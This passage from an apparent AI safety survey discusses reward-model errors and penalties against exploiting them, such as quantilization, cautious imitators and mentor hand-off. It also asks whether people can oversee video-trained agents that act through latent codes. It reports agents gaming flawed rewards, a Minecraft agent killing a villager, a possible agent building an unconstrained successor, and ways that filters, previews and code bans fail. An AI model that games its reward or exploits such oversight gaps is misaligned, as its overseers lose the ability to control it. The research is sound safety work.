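
Tests of two open reward models, which score a language model's answers, suggested that the scores were light-tailed. An automated search for high-scoring strings of text found none that raised the average score enough to justify the added KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. But the search couldn't cover every string, and in practice errors in the scores probably depend on the quality of the answers.

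Capping the reward prevents unlimited gains, but it can create other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap. VPT's agents could earn only a limited reward in ten minutes, so their reward couldn't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. One of them still learned to collect reward for phantom crafting tables, so a bounded reward doesn't prevent ordinary exploits.

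Changing the penalty is another option. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a cap on Rényi divergence rules out unlimited gains for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. One version of this measure is

ln Σ p(x)² / q(x),

with the agent's distribution p and the prior q. Squaring p makes it much more expensive to raise the probability of something extremely rare, even to a modest level. In the example above, getting an error above a million in one game out of 100,000 would cost 18 nats instead of 0.0003.

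*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested penalties based on chi-squared divergence, a measure closely related to KL divergence, in five environments. Without a penalty, agents exploited the reward in all five. Chi-squared penalties generally did as well as KL penalties or better. The paper also compared penalties on the agent's actions with penalties on how often it gets into each situation. In simulations of glucose monitoring and pandemic control, penalties on actions never improved on the original policy's true performance. A penalty on actions alone may miss cases where similar-looking actions lead to very different situations.

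### Sampling from the better part of human behavior

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization that limits how much more likely any act can become. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the options by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, such as what people would do. If D(a) is the probability of option a under that distribution, the quantilizer picks it with probability at most

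D(a)/q.

If people destroy a village in one game in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chooses among whole games does so in at most one in 10,000. Its KL divergence from human play is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. An agent limited only by a KL cap of 4.6 nats could destroy a village in about 38% of games.

The same factor limits the expected harm. If people do an average of $1 of damage per game, the quantilizer does an average of at most $100, even if its reward doesn't penalize damage. Taylor proved that no other method achieves more reward with the same guarantee.

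The bound also limits successes. If people make some item in one game in a million, this quantilizer makes it in at most one in 10,000. The bound applies to each choice separately, so an agent that quantilizes every frame with q = 0.5 could double the odds of trouble at each of 12,000 frames in one game. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Choosing among whole games avoids part of this problem, but the agent then has to predict how each game would go or try out many copies, which is easier on a virtual computer than in the real world.

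A quantilizer built on a cloned policy can repeat the clone's errors, but it makes them at most 1/q times as likely. If q is 0.01 and the clone wrongly gives an act a probability of one in a million, the quantilizer takes that act with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) built agents called quantilizers by cloning the best-scoring part of human play in three simple tasks with flawed rewards. In a pinball game, for example, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer is assumed not to want. Agents trained only for reward exploited the flaw in every task, and the quantilizers did better than them on the intended objective. But only one quantilizer, on a hopping task, clearly beat plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than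 imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, where the theory gave the strongest guarantee. Scarce data may be one reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games.

### How much of this applies to real agents?

Unlike a neural network, the theorem's ideal imitator measures a program's simplicity by its length, regardless of running time, so an astronomically long search for the best policy still counts as simple. No network trained on video could contain such a search. A real prior may give "maximize reward from 2030" far less weight than the theorem requires, or none that an agent could use. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but they see it as a model of very careful, open-minded prediction and expect the problem to become more relevant as systems improve.

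In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent also has to find the high-reward act by chance. VPT's agents trained for about 1.3 million games, so an act with a one-in-a-million chance per game would have occurred about once, probably too rarely for the agent to learn it. This protection weakens as training grows. At Standard Intelligence's rate of more than a million trials an hour, such an act could occur every hour. An agent that can plan might find the act without trying it first.

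Developers can also stop training early or use a tight penalty, which probably prevents many ordinary failures. Kwa and colleagues cite evidence that a language model's true performance starts to fall only after the model has moved far enough from its starting point. In the teacher experiment, GPT-3.5 preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat agents 82% of the time, so a tighter limit helped. But it preferred the untrained model to both, so even 10 nats was too much. To know when to stop, developers need a measure of quality, other than the reward, that detects the failure they fear. Average quality may not be enough, because it would hardly change if a harmful act happened in one game in 10,000.

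Another objection is that keeping an AI close to human behavior defeats the purpose of using one. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader wrote that the approach works until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another argued that an AI could pursue normal ends, such as curing malaria, by abnormal means. The researchers accept part of this objection, since they expect their remedy to allow decently superhuman performance but not the best possible.

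### An imitator that asks for help

That remedy is to replace the ordinary prior with the cautious imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's work on online imitation, which gives each action its lowest plausible probability and otherwise asks the demonstrator. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those it still takes seriously, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would. It follows that

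KL(agent‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator).

Any cap on the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator then also caps its divergence from the real person. If the person would never wipe the disk, the imitator assigns this zero probability, so the agent can't do it under any finite cap. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

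In a toy test, Cohen and colleagues had the cautious imitator learn a travel agent's restaurant choices for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, it asked her an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. The probability of asking falls toward zero over time. But nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a realistic task. A group of separately trained networks could replace the set of models, and the agent would ask for help when the networks disagree. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

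The remedy is especially hard to apply to web video. Hired people would have to answer the agent's requests for help in place of the uploaders. At the toy test's average rate, an agent acting 20 times a second would ask for help about every three seconds, and there is far more to learn in Minecraft than in choosing restaurants. The guarantee also requires correct action labels. If an inverse dynamics model sometimes labels a key press that never happened, every model trained on its labels may give that press too much probability, and the lowest estimate would no longer be safe.

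Newer work lets the agent act for itself most of the time and hand over control in unfamiliar situations. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which considers it possible to receive −L, a huge loss. In familiar situations, experience makes this loss seem very unlikely. In a new one, the agent can't rule it out. If it gives probability p to receiving −L from then on, it expects a value of at most

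1 − (L + 1)p,

and it hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 2,000, a one-in-1,000 chance of the loss is enough. When the clock first shows 2030, such an agent would hand over control instead of switching to a new plan.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. The agent also learns to perform at least about as well as its best mentor, while consulting mentors less and less often. But the ideal version can't be computed, and it avoids harmless new things as well as dangerous ones. It might also build a successor without the same restriction, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

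The mentor may be a trusted AI policy instead of a person, but a policy cloned from web video would be a poor choice. The agent would ask it for help in unfamiliar situations, where a cloned policy is least reliable.

A more practical test of familiarity is to compare the current situation with earlier ones. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help if the action it is considering was never taken in a sufficiently similar situation. Whether a video-trained agent would ask depends on how it measures similarity between frames. The VPT agent that killed a villager under some leaves apparently mistook him for a tree, so the scene might have looked familiar by its own measure, in which case it would not have asked for help.

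## Can people oversee an agent that acts through latent codes?

To decide whether to stop an agent, a person has to work out what it is about to do. This is already difficult when the agent presses keys. It is harder when the agent picks latent codes, because the person must also interpret the codes, which have no fixed meaning.

### From the frame to the keypress

Suppose a Minecraft agent is facing an oak tree. Its latent policy receives the frame and picks code 5. An action decoder turns code 5 into "hold the attack button", and cracks appear in the bark.

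A person can understand the frame but can't tell which part of it the agent is responding to. A latent code such as 5 is only a number, so to learn what it means, someone has to look up video clips that got the same code or have the forward model generate a preview of the next frame. The keypress is the easiest part to read because Minecraft's developers decided what a button such as attack does, and it does the same thing for every player.

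Neither a latent code nor a keypress shows what the agent intends, since the same button chops a tree and hits a villager. Lumine 2 can write out its reasoning before it acts, which gives people something to check, but FDM-1 acts without any written reasoning.

A code is also less specific than a keypress, because it describes a change in the picture. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, found that a simulated robot could reach 95% of the results they sampled by at least two different movements. Such movements share a code, so someone who understood the code perfectly would know the intended result but not which movement the robot would use. *CLAW* (2026) describes a related problem in the survival game Crafter, where the picture can change considerably even when the player's recorded command is to do nothing.

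Good latent codes can carry about as much information about a robot's task as the video does. In *CARE* (2026), a classifier had to identify which task a video showed. It was right 31% of the time from the opening frame alone, 84% with the next nine codes added, and 80% with the next nine frames added instead. With codes from LAPA, it was right 64% of the time. The classifier chose from a list of known tasks, so it couldn't have recognized a goal that wasn't on the list, and the experiment didn't test whether people could read the codes.

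### Does a code keep its meaning?

Schmidt and Jiang plotted LAPO's codes for each game and colored every point by the true action, so they could tell that a cluster meant "left". Someone who has only web video would see the clusters but have no true actions to color them by. With Genie's robot codes, Bruce and colleagues applied the same code five times from each of three starting pictures, and the arm moved in the same direction every time.

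Later researchers moved codes from one video to another. In *ViPRA* (2025), codes from a video of upward motion made a robot move up in a scene where it had originally moved down. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), codes swapped between first-person videos of people changed how the hands and objects moved but left the scene mostly intact. Such examples, of which *LAPT-Scale* includes only three, show that a code can keep its meaning in a new scene, but not how often it does.

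In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) measured this on a large scale. They took codes from one natural video, applied them to an unrelated one, inferred the codes again from the result, and used those to predict the original video. On videos of human activities, the prediction error rose by only 3% to 34%. The error rose least for discrete codes, but their predictions were less accurate to begin with.

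The codes depended on position in the picture. A code taken from a man walking left made a flying ball stop and drift left. When Garrido and colleagues applied such a code to a video of two people, only the person closest to the man's position started walking. The code meant something like "whatever is here moves left". They also trained a small network to translate known robot commands into codes. Without earlier frames of the scene, the network produced a code for no movement. A dictionary with one meaning per code would therefore be misleading.

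Latent codes can be harder to interpret when the camera viewpoint changes. In *Olaf-World*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize eight movement and camera commands from the codes of an earlier system, AdaWorld. The classifier's F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.60 on first-person video and 0.48 when they applied it to third-person video. They explain that a latent action model learns from one clip at a time and never compares codes between clips, so "forward" can get a different code in each. Tying codes to the direction in which a pretrained video model's features change raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.63, but the gap between viewpoints remained.

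The remedy didn't help in another setting. Xie and colleagues, who developed the agent-state method, added the remedy to LAOM and measured how much the codes changed when only a still background was different. On a normalized scale, LAOM's codes changed by 0.28 with or without the remedy, compared with 0.69 for LAPO and 0.14 for their own method.

Maps of codes can also make different robots' codes look more alike than they are. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026), codes from three robot datasets lie close together on a map, and codes from one robot produce similar movements in generated video of another. But in *Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (2026), a classifier identified the robot from its codes with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy was 77.9% when it used records of the robots' hand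 movements instead, so part of the difference lies in the movements themselves. The two papers study different models, but a flat map could easily hide differences that a classifier would find.

Some codes that work in one situation can't be carried out in another. Ki and colleagues took codes that their simulated robot could carry out in one situation and searched for movements that would produce them in others. For 73% of these transfers, they found no movement that came close enough, though the search was limited and some of the codes may have been possible. When a code is impossible, the decoder still outputs an action, and the result differs from what the code describes.

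The numerical precision a computer uses can change which latent codes an agent picks. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) includes a small test of Moto, a robot policy that predicts latent codes. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers changed 74% of the predicted codes and shifted the robot's arm movements by 60% of their average size. Random codes shifted them by 133%. The test covered only one instruction, and the switch also affected the action decoder, so the codes may not explain the whole shift. Still, an overseer who had checked the agent's codes on one machine couldn't assume that it would pick the same ones on another.

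*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether codes represent actions an agent can take or only motions that look similar. Researchers would learn codes from passive video, match them to a new robot's controls, and compare the result with an inverse dynamics model trained directly on robot data. This is a research plan with no results yet.

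### What inspecting VPT found

VPT should be easier to oversee than an agent that acts through latent codes, because it outputs key presses and mouse movements. Jucys and colleagues inspected the version trained to make a diamond pickaxe and found that it killed a penned-in villager in about 30% of episodes.

The researchers first examined the network's attention, which determines how much weight it gives to each frame in its six-second memory. It gave the most weight to the latest three or four frames and to a few earlier ones, such as the moment a block broke. These key frames may help the agent track its progress through a task that takes several minutes, though the researchers call this speculative. When they erased the agent's memory at every step, it barely managed to chop one log.

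The researchers suspected that the agent might have the villager problem, because image models often make this kind of mistake, and built the scene to test it. They didn't discover the problem by looking inside the network. Maps of which pixels influenced the agent later showed that, from a distance, it responded more to a tree's leaves than to its trunk. This is consistent with the mistake, but such maps are not very reliable.

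They also tried to find the part of the network responsible. They recorded 300 frames in which the agent attacked the villager and then looked up to chop the logs above him. For each frame, they switched off 8,192 internal outputs one at a time, about 2.5 million tests in total. Switching off a single output mattered only when the agent was already unsure what to do, and never when it was certain that it should attack. The cause could still lie in several parts acting together, which this method can't detect.

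Watching the agent was slow too. In one early trial, the researchers gave it enough logs for a crafting table, and it picked them up in the inventory, dropped them and went to chop more. Seeing this again took more than 500 further episodes, or over 125 hours of processor time at about 15 minutes each. When the researchers placed a villager on each side of the agent, it went for each about half the time in roughly 100 runs, but in a few runs it ignored both. A handful of trials can therefore be very misleading.

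The study covers one trained network, and a retrained copy might not make the same mistake. But the researchers also easily got STEVE-1 to chop up village houses, so VPT may not be unusual. The same work would be harder with latent codes, because Jucys and colleagues could follow the probability of the attack button from frame to frame, but with codes they would first have to find out which ones meant "attack" in that scene.

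### Where a constraint can act

Developers could block an agent when it picks a code, when the forward model previews the result, or when the decoder outputs an action.

Banning a code could prevent a visible result no matter how the agent would produce it. Someone could try all eight of Genie's codes in many scenes to learn what they do, but LAPA has 4,096. A ban also works badly when one code covers the same result from different causes. Suppose a code means that a door opens, whether the agent or someone else opens it. Banning it stops the agent from opening doors, but may also stop it from standing still when it expects somebody to come in. If several codes stand for the same action, as in the game where LAPO had four clusters per action, banning one leaves the others available. None of these studies tested banning codes as a safety measure.

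A preview could show harm that a keypress doesn't reveal. If the agent is about to hit a villager, the forward model might show the villager flinching, and a person or a classifier could cancel the action. But a preview of the next frame can't show later consequences, such as the villager dying after 20 punches or someone needing a deleted file next week.

A preview can also be wrong, because the forward model may copy parts of the next frame that leaked into the code, as in the frame-swap test by Lee and colleagues. The preview also skips the action decoder, so it still looks right if the decoder turns the code into the wrong key. In 2024, Genie generated about one frame a second, while a Minecraft agent acts 20 times a second. Genie also kept only 16 frames in memory and sometimes generated unrealistic futures.

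Researchers have tested previews for planning, though not for vetoing harmful actions. In *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), predictions made from a robot policy's codes captured how hands and objects moved, and became less accurate when the researchers swapped the codes. Garrido and colleagues had their system preview the results of many command sequences and pick the one that ended closest to a goal image. The system moved a robot arm to a target about as well as a similar model that had learned from labeled actions. But the version with the best previews didn't make the best plans, so a realistic preview is weak evidence that a plan will work.

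A filter on the decoded action checks exactly what the game or computer will receive, so it works even if the latent code has no clear meaning. It could block the Delete key or require approval for a payment. But the same mouse click can hit a tree or a villager, and a filter that checks only the action can't distinguish the two. An agent that can't press Delete may also find the same command in a menu.

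Jucys and colleagues tried such a filter on VPT in a preliminary experiment. When the agent faces a tree, it often gives attacking a probability above 99.99%, so they let it attack only when that probability was at least 99%. It stopped attacking the villager and punching the air, and it still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe. But then it got stuck trying to dig through the grass and couldn't finish its task. The filter also relies on the agent giving attacking a lower probability when it faces a villager than when it faces a tree, so it wouldn't stop an agent that gave a wrong attack a high probability.

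An overseer can also check a code after each action. Ki and colleagues decoded a code into an action, carried it out, inferred a new code from what happened, and measured the distance between the two codes. A large distance means the original code didn't describe the real result. They used this to study failures in training. An overseer could also use it to detect that the codes have become unreliable, but this would come too late if the action just taken was irreversible.

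### Keeping to codes in the data

Developers can restrict a policy to codes that occur in the data instead of judging codes one by one. The aim is for reinforcement learning to select the best of the recorded behavior without producing new behavior.

Zhou, Bajracharya and Held (2020), in *PLAS*, did this with codes learned from recorded actions, not from video. They trained an encoder to turn each action a, taken in situation s, into a code z, and a decoder to turn s and z back into the action. Training also pushed the codes toward a standard bell curve, so that codes near its center decode to actions like those in the data. A policy then learned to pick the code with the highest expected reward, with every number in the code restricted to

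−2 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 2.

Unlike with a KL penalty, the agent can choose any code in the range at no cost, however rare the action.

In one test, a real robot had to learn to slide along the edge of a cloth from data that came mostly from an earlier agent's practice. Plain imitation failed, while PLAS did about as well as an expert policy. In simulated walking and running tasks, PLAS usually matched or beat earlier methods when the data mixed good and mediocre behavior, but it was often worse when all the data came from a mediocre agent.

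Zhou and colleagues also tested letting the agent slightly adjust the decoded action. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, allowing changes of up to 0.1 (actions ranged from −1 to 1) raised a simulated walker's score from 45 to 67 but lowered a one-legged hopper's from 33 to 18. Developers may therefore be tempted to loosen the constraint when doing so improves performance.

A simple range works less well for codes learned from video because, as Ki and colleagues found, a code halfway between two possible ones can itself be impossible. Their method, LAPIS, therefore starts from the codes that occurred in each situation. A critic estimates how likely each code is to lead to the goal, and LAPIS keeps those that score above a threshold for that situation. A policy then learns to generate codes like these, using flow matching so that it doesn't average them.

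Improving a policy that chooses latent codes provably improves the real agent too, under three conditions. The same action in the same situation must always have the same result, each code must stand for a single result in a given situation, and the decoder must always find an action that produces that result. Real video of people rarely meets the first two conditions.

With action labels for 5% of the data, LAPIS moved a block to its target in 62% of trials. A method that used the same codes but simply maximized the critic's score succeeded in 4%. The more strongly that method maximized the score, the further its codes moved from the data and the less often the robot's movements matched the codes. LAPIS was the best of the methods using latent codes on all five object-moving tasks, but in a maze it reached the goal only 49% of the time, compared with 89% for another method. LAPIS also doesn't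 strictly confine its policy to codes that occur in the data, because the policy is a network that can generate new ones.

Even perfect confinement would apply only to single steps. Suppose one person deletes a folder because it has a backup, and another deletes a backup because the original folder is safe. Both deletions are in the data and look ordinary on the screen. An agent confined to such steps can delete the folder and then its backup, which neither person would have done. A policy that remembered what it had deleted could treat the second deletion as a new situation, but a policy that receives only the current screen can't.

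Rare steps can add up in the same way. If one person in ten would take each of ten steps, and the choices are independent, only one person in ten billion would take all ten. An agent confined to recorded codes can take all ten every time if this earns more reward. But under an agent-first KL penalty, doing so would count as a divergence of 23 nats. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ki and colleagues tested for such sequences, since they measured only how well their agents performed.
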